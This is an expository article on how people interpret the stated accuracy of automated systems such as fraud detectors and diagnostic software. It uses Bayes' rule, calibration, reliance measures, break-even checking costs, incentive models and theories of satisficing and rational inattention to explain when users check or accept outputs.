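# How people use the stated accuracy of automated systems when they decide whether to act

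## What an accuracy rate says about a single output

Many automated systems come with an accuracy rate. The supplier of a fraud detector or a scan reader, for example, tests it on cases with known answers and publishes the share it got right, say 90%. The person using the system then has to decide whether to follow an output, check it first or set it aside. Statisticians, psychologists, physicians and computer scientists have studied how people make that choice and how much the published figure affects it. The choice is difficult partly because the figure describes a large batch of outputs, while the decision concerns one.

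Even when a supplier honestly reports that its fraud detector is 90% accurate, the chance that a particular flagged claim is fraudulent can be far from 90%. A benefits officer reviewing the claim could easily mistake one figure for the other.

### How often a flag is right

*Stated accuracy* is the share of correct outputs that a system's maker or operator reports, usually from past test cases. *Observed accuracy* is the share that a user sees while working with the system. Both combine two kinds of correct output, flagging a fraudulent claim and leaving an honest one alone, and the officer needs a separate rate for each. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the system flags, and *specificity* is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. The *base rate*, which medical writers call prevalence, is the share of true cases among all the cases the system is applied to. The officer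 wants to know the *positive predictive value*, which is the share of flagged cases that are true cases.

Bayes' rule gives it from the other three. With base rate *b*,

$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times b}{\text{sensitivity} \times b + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - b)}$$

The probability that a flagged case is correctly flagged is the share of all cases that the system flags correctly, divided by the share that it flags at all. This probability depends on how common the flagged condition is. Suppose a fraud detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity checks 10,000 claims. If 1% of the claims are fraudulent, it flags 90 fraudulent claims and 990 legitimate ones, so about 8% of the flagged claims are fraudulent. If half of the claims are fraudulent, it flags 4,500 fraudulent claims and 500 legitimate ones, so 90% of the flagged claims are fraudulent.

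| Among 10,000 cases | Base rate 1% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| True cases flagged | 90 | 4,500 |
| True cases missed | 10 | 500 |
| Non-cases flagged | 990 | 500 |
| Non-cases left unflagged | 8,910 | 4,500 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Positive predictive value | 8.3% | 90% |
| Accuracy of a rule that never flags anything | 99% | 50% |

In the first population, the detector raises 1,080 flags, and 990 of them are false because so many of the claims are honest. The officer's flagged claim is therefore probably honest. In the second population, the same detector, with the same stated accuracy of 90%, is right about nine flags in ten.

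A flag from this detector multiplies the odds of fraud by nine (sensitivity divided by the false-flag rate, 0.9 / 0.1). If the odds were 1 to 99 before the flag, they become 9 to 99, or one chance in twelve. If they were even, they become 9 to 1. The flag is informative in both cases, but how likely fraud is after a flag depends on the starting odds, which the officer can't work out from the overall accuracy. Overall accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity weighted by the base rate, so when both are 90%, as here, it is 90% at any base rate.

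The history behind the bottom row of the table begins in 1884, when John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. His forecasts were correct 96.6% of the time. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) reports that 100 of the 2,803 forecasts were for a tornado and that 28 of those were correct, out of 51 tornadoes that occurred. The forecasts were still useful, because a tornado was about fifteen times as likely after a warning as on an average occasion. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a score that reflects this, calculated as sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Finley's forecasts score 0.52, and a rule that never warns scores zero.

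The same is true of current medical systems. The meta-analysis *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* reports that when software checks brain scans for bleeding in unselected emergency patients, among whom bleeds are uncommon, 49.6 to 60.8% of its alerts are correct. When the software gives no alert, it is correct over 94% of the time at every base rate considered.

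A related mistake is to read sensitivity as predictive value. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* gives the example of the blood test for prostate cancer. About 86% of patients with the cancer test positive, and many people wrongly infer from this that a positive result almost certainly means cancer.

### Test cases and cases in use

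A detector's sensitivity and specificity depend on the kind of case it is given, although the example so far has treated them as fixed. Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019) point out in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* that the data used to train and test a model may look very different from the cases it is later used on. A user then has little information besides the stated figure, some domain knowledge and a limited number of observed outputs.

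*A Fast and Generalizable Deep Neural Network* describes a detector for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. On one collection of recordings, it caught 99.2% of cases with a specificity of 89.7%, meaning it correctly cleared 89.7% of non-cases. On another, it caught 58.3% of cases with a specificity of 99.3%. If 2% of the people tested have the condition, roughly the rate in community screening, Bayes' rule implies that a flag is right about 16% of the time with the first pair of figures and 63% with the second. The second is higher because, when true cases are rare, the chance that a flag is right depends mostly on specificity.

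Such shifts do not always happen. *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for pulmonary hypertension* reviews several systems that read heart tracings for signs of high pressure in the lungs' arteries. One system's sensitivity rose from 81.0% on its developers' own patients to 93.9% on outside patients, while its specificity fell from 79.6% to 58.7%. Another system's figures hardly changed. A user can't tell from the stated figure alone which of these to expect.

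Publishing the positive predictive value instead of accuracy doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system*, a study protocol on prostate biopsies, explains that a predictive value depends on the base rate of the test data. A developer who fills half the test set with fraudulent claims, to have enough of them to count, could truthfully report that 90% of flags were right. In the population with 1% fraud, only 8.3% of flags would be right.

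### Averages and the reference class problem

Even if the test cases perfectly match the cases in use, the 90% is an average, and it can hide large differences between cases. Suppose four fifths of claims are routine and the detector is right on 98% of them, while the remaining fifth are unusual and it is right on 58%. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but hardly any individual claim has a 90% chance of being classified correctly.

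*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own measurements, its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks lasting several hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. A researcher with a coding task of that kind would be unwise to plan around the 46% rate.

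Using the rate for similar cases instead requires deciding which similarities matter. The officer's claim may be unusual in form, come from a self-employed person and concern a small sum, and the detector may have a different accuracy rate for each of those groups. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. One case belongs to many classes with different rates, and the data don't determine which class is the right one. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the problem also arises for people who don't define probability as a frequency. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) similarly argues that the problem remains if we treat a probability as a degree of belief rather than a physical tendency, because we still have to decide which facts should constrain the belief.

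Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, use an old example about gatecrashers at a rodeo. Of everyone who attended, 99% failed to pay, compared with 10% of the former Boy Scouts and 33% of the Canadians. The question is whether Alfred, a Canadian former Boy Scout, paid. Alfred is the only member of the narrowest class, Canadian former Boy Scouts, so there is no record to consult for the class that seems best to use. Narrowing the class makes it more relevant but leaves less data in it. Roth and Tolbert note that training a machine-learning model amounts to finding such groupings automatically, so it has the same problem.

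Roth and Tolbert's own thesis is more hopeful about large numbers of predictions. When two models fit the data equally well but often disagree about individuals, their method takes the people to whom the first model gives a clearly higher probability than the second, and counts how many are true cases. The count can't match both models' predictions, so at least one model is wrong about that group, and its owner can correct it. Repeating the procedure brings the models closer together and never makes either less accurate. By their rough calculation, about 34,000 data points would bring two fairly good models to within five percentage points of each other on 95% of cases. This is a good reason to prefer a supplier who reports rates for many subgroups over one who reports a single average. The procedure still doesn't settle the probability for Alfred or for the claim on the officer's desk, and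 Roth and Tolbert say explicitly that no amount of this kind of data could.

### Confidence scores and calibration

Some systems attach a probability to each output, called a *confidence score*, which is distinct from the system's overall accuracy. A detector that is correct on 90% of claims overall can give one claim a score of 97% and another a score of 55%.

Whether the score can be trusted depends on its *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the outputs prove right. When a calibrated system gives outputs a score of 70%, seven in ten of them are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, argue that two language models which are both right 90% of the time are not interchangeable. If one is less confident in the answers it gets wrong, users know which answers to check, but if the other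 is equally confident in every answer, users can't tell its errors from its correct answers by its confidence.

A model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help users decide which answers to check. For that, the scores must also differ between right and wrong answers, which statisticians measure separately from calibration.

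ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 language models and asked for a probability with each answer. They graded the probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so that lower is better. Their headline is that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. On that particular pair the evidence is thin. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, at 82.7%, and its Brier score matched that of the supposed winner, Claude Opus 4.6, to three decimal places. The Brier score also rewards simply being right, so it is not a pure measure of calibration. The spread across the other models is more convincing. Five of the 15 did worse than 0.1875, which is what a person would score by guessing at random among the four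 options and saying "25%" each time.

Buyers will rarely find calibration figures in the documentation. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent language models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures. They offer this as an illustration, not a full survey. They also warn that a language model has several kinds of confidence: the probabilities it computes internally, the percentage it gives when asked, and the hedging in its prose. One can be well calibrated while another is not, and most users see only the text.

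### Checking an output and checking the rate

An officer who distrusts the detector could check either a single output or the stated accuracy rate. *Checking an output* means finding out whether that output is right before acting on it, for example by phoning the employer or reading the bank statements. *Checking the rate* means finding out whether the stated accuracy is true for the cases at hand, for example by investigating a random sample of last year's claims and counting the detector's mistakes.

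A confirmed accuracy rate of 90% does not show which tenth of the outputs is wrong, and investigating a single claim adds only one data point about the rate. Ten correct outputs in a row would happen about 35% of the time if the true accuracy were 90%, and about 11% of the time if it were 80%. A random sample of 100 claims with 90 correct still leaves a margin of error of roughly six percentage points either way. The choice of claims matters as much as the number. An officer who investigates only flagged claims will learn the detector's positive predictive value but nothing about the frauds it missed.

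Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make a closely related distinction between misjudging how often the system is correct in general and misjudging whether to follow its recommendation in a particular case. They think these errors need different remedies. Telling people the system's accuracy on test data might correct a mistaken general belief, but it won't do much for someone who knows the figure and doesn't look closely at the case.

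### Measuring reliance

Most experiments on these questions record what people do with a system's outputs, and many use the same few measures. *Reliance* means acting on the system's output. *Trust* is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people about it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) insist on distinguishing the two in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, because a person may distrust a system and still have to use it.

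Yin and colleagues measured reliance in two ways that many later experiments also use. Their participants made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and could then revise their own. The *agreement fraction* is the share of a person's final decisions that match the model's prediction. The *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the model's prediction.

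Two people can have the same agreement fraction (the share of their final answers that match the system's) but different switch fractions (the share of initial disagreements in which they adopt the system's answer). Suppose each person faces 40 cases. One starts out agreeing with the system on 30 and switches on 2 of the other 10. The other starts out agreeing on 20 and switches on 12 of the other 20. Both end with an agreement fraction of 80%, but their switch fractions are 20% and 60%. The first person mostly agreed with the system from the start, while the second usually switched after disagreeing. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that one cannot infer reliance when a person's first answer already matches the output.

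To judge whether following the system was a good idea, which neither fraction shows, researchers sort the cases by whether the output was right. *Over-reliance* is following outputs that are wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting outputs that are right. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), for example, counts over-reliance as the share of wrong outputs that people switched to after first disagreeing, and under-reliance as the share of right outputs that they did not switch to.

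Guo and colleagues object that this grades people with hindsight. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, the person alone is right 60% of the time, and nothing in the cases reveals which outputs are bad. The best policy is always to follow the system, yet under the usual definition a person who does so is over-relying whenever the system is wrong. Guo and colleagues would instead look at cases where the person and the system disagree, and compare how often people follow the system with how often an ideally rational person would, given the same information. They distinguish between the loss caused by following the system too often or too seldom and the loss caused by following it in the wrong cases. The objection seems right, and it is a reason for caution about any experiment that reports over-reliance without saying whether participants had a way to spot the errors. The hindsight definition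 is still the common one in the literature.

Measuring the switch fraction also requires the person to give an answer before seeing the output. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used a step-by-step procedure like this, but much real work doesn't follow one. The benefits officer, for example, sees the flag as soon as they open the claim, so there is no record of what they would have decided without it.

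## When checking an output is worth its cost

Accepting an output without checking it can be sensible, because a check takes time, a good system is usually right, and some errors do little harm. To judge whether skipping a check is reasonable or careless, we have to compare the time and effort it would take with the harm it would be likely to prevent.

### The break-even rule

A check prevents a loss only if the output is wrong and the check reveals the error. It is therefore worth making when

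$$\text{error rate} \times \text{chance the check finds the error} \times \text{loss avoided} > \text{cost of checking}$$

Suppose the benefits office loses 1,000 units of value when it acts on a wrong output, and a check finds 80% of errors but uses 20 units' worth of the officer's time and attention. The break-even error rate is 20 / (0.8 × 1,000), or 2.5%. If the loss is 10,000 units instead, the break-even rate falls to 0.25%.

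| Chance that the output is right | Expected saving from a check, loss of 1,000 | Expected saving from a check, loss of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80 | 800 |
| 98% | 16 | 160 |
| 99% | 8 | 80 |

If a check costs 20 and an error costs 1,000, the officer should check when the system is 90% accurate but not when it is 98% accurate. If an error costs 10,000, checking is worthwhile even at 99% accuracy.

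The rule uses the error rate for the output in question, which may be far from the stated one. If 1% of claims are fraudulent, the fraud detector with 90% sensitivity and specificity is wrong on about 92% of the claims it flags and about 0.1% of those it doesn't. The officer should check every flagged claim. Checking an unflagged claim would save only about 9 on average, even if a missed fraud cost 10,000.

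Using one average rate for everything also wastes checks. Suppose again that the detector is right on 98% of routine claims and 58% of unusual ones, and that 20 claims in 100 are unusual. An officer who knows only the 90% average checks all 100, at a cost of 2,000, and prevents losses of 8,000. Checking only the unusual ones costs 400 and prevents losses of 6,720, which leaves the office 320 better off.

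The simple rule assumes that checking never does harm. If the officer also wrongly overturns 1% of correct outputs, losing 1,000 each time, the break-even error rate rises from 2.5% to about 3.7%.

### A model of delegation and checking

The "loss avoided" by finding an error may be less than the full loss, because someone has to redo the work and may get it wrong. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) includes this in a model of a worker who can do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI system. The worker chooses the probability of delegating, *d*, and how much effort to put into checking delegated tasks, *s*. Both range from 0 to 1.

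A *detection function*, φ(*s*), gives the chance that this effort reveals an error. It is zero without effort and rises with diminishing returns, since the first minutes of checking catch the obvious mistakes. The worker gains *b* from a success and loses ℓ from a failure. The system succeeds with probability *p<sub>a</sub>* and the worker with probability *p<sub>w</sub>*. Doing the task by hand costs *C<sub>w</sub>* and checking costs *C<sub>v</sub>*(*s*). The net benefit of checking, which Huang and colleagues call the *verification surplus*, is

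$$\Phi(s) = (1-p_a)\,\big[(b+\ell)\,p_w - C_w\big]\,\phi(s) - C_v(s)$$

This is the break-even rule again, with the bracketed expression as the loss avoided. Turning a failure into a success is worth *b* + ℓ, but the second attempt only sometimes succeeds, and the worker has to pay for it.

In their illustration, the worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure. The worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand, and the system succeeds 65% of the time. Checking costs *s*, and the detection function is 1 − 1/(1 + 2α*s*), where α is the worker's checking ability. If doing the task by hand costs 2.5, the expression in brackets is 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8. The first bit of checking effort brings in 0.35 × 8 × 2α, or 5.6α, per unit of cost, so checking is worth starting only if α is above about 0.18.

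If the system's success rate rises to 95%, the return falls to 0.05 × 8 × 2α, or 0.8α. The threshold for α rises sevenfold, to 1.25, because errors are one-seventh as common. Huang and colleagues let α range only from 0 to 1 in this example, so no worker in it would check the better system.

The same numbers show how much checking ability matters with the weaker system:

| Checking ability (α) | Share of errors caught at 65% | Final success rate | System success rate at which checking stops |
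|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0% | 65% | 58% |
| 0.25 | 15% | 69% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 76% | 87.5% |
| 1 | 58% | 80% | 93.75% |

All four workers delegate because it saves them the effort of doing the task. The first two succeed less often than the 75% they would achieve by hand, but by their own standards this isn't a mistake, since they value the saved effort more than the lost successes.

Workers in this model can also change their behavior abruptly. Their expected payoff is linear in the probability of delegating, so they do best by delegating always or never. Delegating without checking lowers the success rate by ten percentage points, which reduces the expected payoff by 14 × 0.1 = 1.4. A poor checker therefore switches from doing every task by hand to delegating every task unchecked once their manual cost exceeds 1.4. A fast worker, with a manual cost of 0.5, switches once α exceeds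 about 0.59, and then delegates every task and checks with 87% of the maximum effort.

The change from unchecked to checked delegation is less abrupt because, with this detection function, checking effort rises gradually from zero as α passes the threshold. Effort jumps only under other assumptions, for example if a little checking finds almost nothing.

A better system can lead to worse work. If the system's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, the manual cost above which people delegate without checking falls from 1.4 to 0.7. Poor checkers whose manual cost is between those values used to do the task by hand and succeed 75% of the time, but now they delegate it and succeed 70% of the time. Time pressure can have a similar effect, because some workers no longer have time to do the task themselves and check too poorly for checking to be worthwhile.

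These numbers are invented, and the model has only a slight connection to real data. Huang and colleagues took one clinician from a set of chest X-ray readings and counted a case as a success if all 14 diagnoses matched the experts'. Of 38 cases, the clinician got 17 right alone and 15 right with the AI's help, in about a third less time. The AI alone got 14 right. From the one-case difference between the AI alone and the clinician with its help, they infer that the clinician detected 9% of the AI's errors. They offer this estimate as a demonstration of the method, and it shouldn't count as evidence that clinicians check this little.

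### Who bears the loss

Most of the loss from an error often falls on someone other than the person deciding whether to check. In the same illustration, the employer gains 14 from a success, loses 12 from a failure, and counts only 30% of the worker's effort as its own cost. With the 95% system and a manual cost of 2.5, the employer benefits from checking by anyone with an α above 0.16, while the worker benefits only if α is above 1.25. A worker between those values can reasonably decide not to check, even though the employer would consider that careless.

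The employer could give the worker a larger stake in the result. But the gap between success and failure would have to grow from 14 to 30 before a worker with an α of 0.5 would start checking the 95% system, and to about 137 for the 99% system.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this general difficulty the *human-AI contracting paradox*. As the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative describes their argument, reviewing outputs that are almost always correct still takes effort, so the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as the system improves. A firm might delay adoption, rely on the system alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps its staff engaged.

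Yin, Su and Li prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026). Suppose a worker who puts in effort *e* corrects a share *e* of the system's errors, at a personal cost of *e*²/2, and receives a fixed sum for each correct output. More effort changes the result only when the system is wrong, so the reward per unit of effort is the payment multiplied by the error rate. To get an effort of 0.8, the employer must pay 8 per correct output when 10% of outputs are wrong, 80 when 1% are wrong, and 800 when 0.1% are wrong. The effort costs the worker only 0.32, and nearly all the money goes on outputs that would have been correct anyway.

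For these simple payments, the expected cost must grow at least in proportion to one over the error rate. Yin, Su and Li show that the cost also rises without limit as the error rate approaches zero under more elaborate schemes that depend only on how many outputs turn out correct, including random spot checks, bonuses for high overall accuracy and comparisons with other workers. The minimum they prove for these schemes grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of one over the error rate.

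The proof assumes that pay can't go below zero. An employer who could fine a worker 80 for each missed error would not need to pay 80 for each correct output, but few workers would accept such a contract. The proof also assumes that people check only for money, but a doctor may also check because they would hate to miss a cancer.

Their remedy is for the employer to plant wrong outputs in a small random share of tasks and pay the worker a bonus for each one corrected. The reward for effort then depends on how often the employer plants errors rather than how often the system makes them. In the example above, planting errors in 5% of tasks with a bonus of 16 produces the same effort of 0.8. The bonuses average 0.64 per task, however accurate the system is, and preparing the planted tasks is an additional expense.

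The scheme works only if people can't recognize a planted error without doing the check. Yin, Su and Li suggest creating these errors by altering real outputs or reusing the system's past mistakes. In their tests on survey and protein data, the method cost about 70 to 80% less for the same statistical precision. The workers in those tests follow the model's own effort formula, so the savings are weak evidence of how real staff would behave. A benefits office would also need a reliable way to remove a planted flag before it affected a claimant's payments.

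### Mistaken beliefs about the error rate

This section has so far assumed that people know the true error rate. When they don't, they may check too little or too much. Say each error causes a loss of 1,000, and a check costs 20 and catches 80% of errors. An officer who believes a system is 98% accurate when it is really 90% accurate skips checks that would each save 80, losing 60 per output. An officer who believes it is 90% accurate when it is really 98% accurate spends 20 on each check to save 16, losing only 4. A needless check wastes at most its cost, but the loss from skipping a worthwhile check grows with the true error rate and the stakes.

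Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, find a similar asymmetry in a model of workers who divide limited time among projects. A better system lets them spend less time on each project and finish more projects. If they know how good the system is, total output rises. If they overrate it, they cut their effort too far, and over some range a more capable system lowers total output. If they underrate it, output still rises with capability, but more slowly.

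Telling people to distrust the system can help or hurt. Qi and Wang find that a firm can sometimes profit when its workers underrate the system. In the model of Huang and colleagues, workers who believe a 65% accurate system is 60% accurate do more by hand, which prevents some harmful delegation but also forgoes some of the gains from delegating.

People who overestimate a system's accuracy may not discover their mistake through experience, because once they stop checking its outputs, they stop seeing its errors. Qi and Wang cite a model by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people supervising a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, for similar reasons.

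Some evidence suggests that people adjust their effort in the direction these models predict. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people tried less hard when they saw a confident AI prediction. They also gave the predictions too little weight overall, more because they overrated their own information than because they underrated the AI. The best policy in the study let the system decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the uncertain ones, along with the prediction. Showing people the predictions added almost nothing to the gain from dividing up the cases.

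### Relying too often and relying in the wrong cases

A person can know a system's exact error rate and still follow the system in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues use three reference scores to separate this problem from relying on the system too often or too rarely. The *rational baseline* is the better of two scores, one from always following the system and the other from always following one's own judgment. The *rational benchmark* is the score of an ideal decision-maker who uses all the information available in each case. The third is the best score anyone could get while following the system exactly as often as the real person did.

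Suppose an officer and a detector disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, so exactly one of them is right each time. The detector is right on 90% of the 70 routine cases and 30% of the 30 unusual ones. If the officer always follows the detector, 72 decisions are correct, which is the baseline. If the officer follows it only on the routine cases and overrules it on the unusual ones, 84 are correct, which is the benchmark.

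Suppose the officer follows the detector on 60 of the routine cases and 20 of the unusual ones, and gets 68 right. Someone who also followed it 80 times but chose those cases as well as possible would get 80 right. The officer has lost 4 correct decisions by relying on the detector too often, which Guo and colleagues call *reliance loss*, and 12 by relying on it in the wrong cases, which they call *discrimination loss*. They divide both losses by the gap between baseline and benchmark, here 12, to compare different experiments. Telling this officer to trust the detector less could recover at most 4 of the 16 lost decisions.

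When Guo and colleagues applied this to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues on law-school admission questions, they found that most of the gap between participants' scores and the ideal score came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations of the AI's answers made people over-rely on it. Participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their scores very little. Guo and colleagues calculated the ideal score from the experiment's own answers, which inflates it, but they reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate.

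Guo and colleagues also reanalyzed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that always following it was close to the best policy. Participants who saw the AI's accuracy figure had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw a heatmap of the words behind its answer, while the two groups had a similar reliance loss. This is puzzling because an overall accuracy figure is the same for every review and can't show which answers are wrong. Guo and colleagues suggest that the figure helped people compare the AI's judgment with their own, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

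In a third experiment, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to estimate the probability that a defendant would be re-arrested and to give a yes-or-no prediction. People who had the AI's help gave better probabilities than people working alone, but their yes-or-no predictions were only about as good.

### Whether people stay good at finding errors

The calculations so far treat the chance of finding an error as fixed. If people notice errors less reliably when errors are rare, each check is worth less than the rule implies. If detection falls from 80% to 40%, the break-even error rate in the first example doubles to 5%.

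Skill may also fade. *The Institutional Window* (2026) sets out a "reliability paradox", due to Singh and colleagues, in which people learn from working through cases where the system fails and lose skill on cases they leave to it. To keep their skill constant, they must work a minimum share of cases themselves:

$$\text{minimum share} = \frac{\text{rate of skill loss}}{\text{rate of learning} \times \text{error rate} + \text{rate of skill loss}}$$

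If people learn ten times as fast as they lose skill, they must handle half of all cases themselves when the system is 90% accurate, and 83% when it is 98% accurate. The paper puts the share for radiology at more than nine cases in ten, which would leave little reason to have the system.

That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that people learn only from failures. The paper shows that the required share still rises with accuracy as long as people learn less from checking a correct output than from dealing with a failure, but the rise can be small. If they learn a fifth as much from a correct output, the shares in the example fall to 26% and 32%. Planted errors could lower the shares further by giving people failures to practice on when the system makes few of its own.

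## Satisficing and limited attention as explanations of acceptance

The break-even rule shows when someone should check an output. Applying it requires an error rate, a chance of finding errors and a loss for each claim, and a benefits officer with forty claims is unlikely to have any of these. Two theories from economics explain accepting outputs unchecked as a choice that people with limited time might reasonably make, whereas psychologists who study automation more often call it a lapse.

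### Simon's stopping rule

Economists traditionally assumed that people know their options, can attach a payoff or a probability to every outcome, and choose the best option. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon saw no evidence that anyone performs these computations in a choice of any complexity. He proposed that people instead sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, look at the options one at a time, and take the first satisfactory one. He called the boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory outcomes the *aspiration level*, a term from psychology. In a 1956 paper, he called this way of choosing *satisficing*.

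One of Simon's examples is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers arrive one by one, and the seller takes the first that reaches that amount. Another example is chess, where finding a good move takes far less work than finding the best one. Simon tested this on two middle-game positions. Sixteen moves could be expected to allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations, but a player looking only for a clearly winning line had to examine fewer than 100.

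The aspiration level also moves. It rises when people easily find satisfactory options and falls when they don't.

Simon's rule suggests how a stated accuracy could affect an officer's decision, though he was not writing about automated advice. The officer can't tell whether a flag is right without checking it, but can read "90% accurate" in the supplier's brochure. If their standard is a source about as reliable as an experienced colleague, which they put at 85%, the figure meets it and they stop looking for evidence. The figure is the same for every claim, so this officer accepts every output, while an officer with a standard of 95% checks every output. Improving the detector from 90% to 99% would not change the first officer's behaviour, but the second would stop checking.

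An officer who reasons like this treats an average as a property of a single output, and specialists make the same mistake. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) discuss a method that gives a set of possible answers instead of one. It guarantees that the sets contain the right answer at a chosen average rate, such as 90%. Some applied papers describe this average guarantee as a "personalized" measure of uncertainty. Hullman and colleagues compare this description to a known misreading of 95% confidence intervals.

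### Whether satisficing is optimizing with search costs

In his 1961 paper on the economics of information, George Stigler considered a used-car buyer who keeps visiting dealers until the expected saving from one more visit no longer covers its cost. If people search this way, the aspiration level is just the point where further searching is no longer worthwhile, and a satisficer is an optimizer who counts the value of their own time. The break-even rule for checking has the same form.

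Simon had already worked out such a rule for the house seller. The best price to hold out for today is the price the seller can expect to get if the house doesn't sell today and they choose well from tomorrow on. To calculate it, the seller needs almost complete information about future offers. Simon thought real sellers start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust their price until they get an offer they accept, without calculating a probability.

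In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon complained that Stigler had poured search theory "back into the old bottle of classical utility maximization". He conceded that aspirations that adapt to experience might, in the long run, lead to the same choices as optimizing. But he objected that an optimizer has to estimate the costs and returns of further search in a situation already too complex to calculate.

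The economist John Conlisk developed this into a regress argument in *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996). If thinking takes effort, then deciding how much to think is a second problem that also takes effort, and deciding how much to think about that is a third. According to *Cognitive Economics*, which summarizes the argument, working out how long to spend on a decision is almost always harder than the original decision.

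The costs grow quickly in the officer's case. To decide whether one check is worth 20 units, the officer needs to know the error rate. Estimating it from a random sample of 100 claims, at 20 units each, would cost 2,000 units, a hundred times as much as the single check. The officer would need another estimate to decide whether the sample is worth drawing.

The regress argument shows that people must at some point stop calculating and use a rule they haven't justified by calculation, but it doesn't show that the rule is an aspiration level. The argument is also weaker for recurring decisions. An office with 10,000 claims a year can take the sample once, at 0.2 units per claim, and apply the result to all of them. Stigler's reading is therefore more plausible for an organization's checking policy than for a busy officer's decision on one claim.

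### Rational inattention

In Christopher Sims's (2003) theory of *rational inattention*, any information about a situation is available to people, but their limited attention restricts how much they can take in. In the version used here, a person starts with some uncertainty, measured as entropy, and loses λ units of utility for each unit by which they reduce it. They choose what to find out and how much. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay (2015) worked out how such a person chooses among a fixed set of options.

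The two-option case fits a person deciding whether to accept or reject an output. Let μ be the chance, before looking, that the output is right. A correct decision (accepting a right output or rejecting a wrong one) pays 1, and an incorrect one pays 0. If *p* is the overall probability of accepting, Matějka and McKay's result gives

$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{right}) = \frac{p\,e^{1/\lambda}}{p\,e^{1/\lambda} + 1 - p}, \qquad P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,e^{1/\lambda}}$$

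The average of these two, weighted by μ and 1 − μ, must equal *p*. Solving for *p* gives

$$p = \frac{\mu}{1 - e^{-1/\lambda}} - \frac{1-\mu}{e^{1/\lambda} - 1}$$

The probability of acceptance reaches 1 when μ = 1/(1 + e<sup>−1/λ</sup>). At or above that value, the person accepts every output without checking it. The threshold is 88% when λ is 0.5 and 98% when λ is 0.25. For comparison, the attention needed to fully settle a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers would reduce the person's payoff by about 0.35 when λ is 0.5 and 0.17 when λ is 0.25.

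Only the ratio of the stakes to the cost of attention, λ, matters, so doubling the payoff has the same effect as halving λ. Someone who accepts an answer unchecked at 88% accuracy would require 98% if twice as much depended on the decision. The tolerable error rate therefore falls from 12% to under 2%, whereas under the break-even rule, doubling the loss only halves it. The drop is larger here because the person can also look more closely when more is at stake.

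The threshold also changes when one kind of error is worse than the other. If accepting a wrong output is twice as bad as rejecting a right one, the threshold at a λ of 0.5 rises from 88% to 98.4%.

Below the threshold the person looks, but looks less closely as the system gets better. These are the results for a λ of 0.5:

| Chance that the output is right | Attention cost per output | Share of wrong outputs accepted | Share of final decisions that are correct |
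|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.154 | 19% | 88% |
| 70% | 0.123 | 30% | 88% |
| 80% | 0.068 | 53% | 88% |
| 90% | 0 | 100% | 90% |

Final accuracy stays the same as the system improves from 60% to 80%, because the person uses the whole gain to save effort. The threshold equals the accuracy that the person would reach by looking with the system's help, so people stop looking once the system alone is that accurate. The third column supports the objection by Guo and colleagues to judging over-reliance with hindsight, because accepting 53% of the wrong outputs is the best this person can do, given the effort that attention takes.

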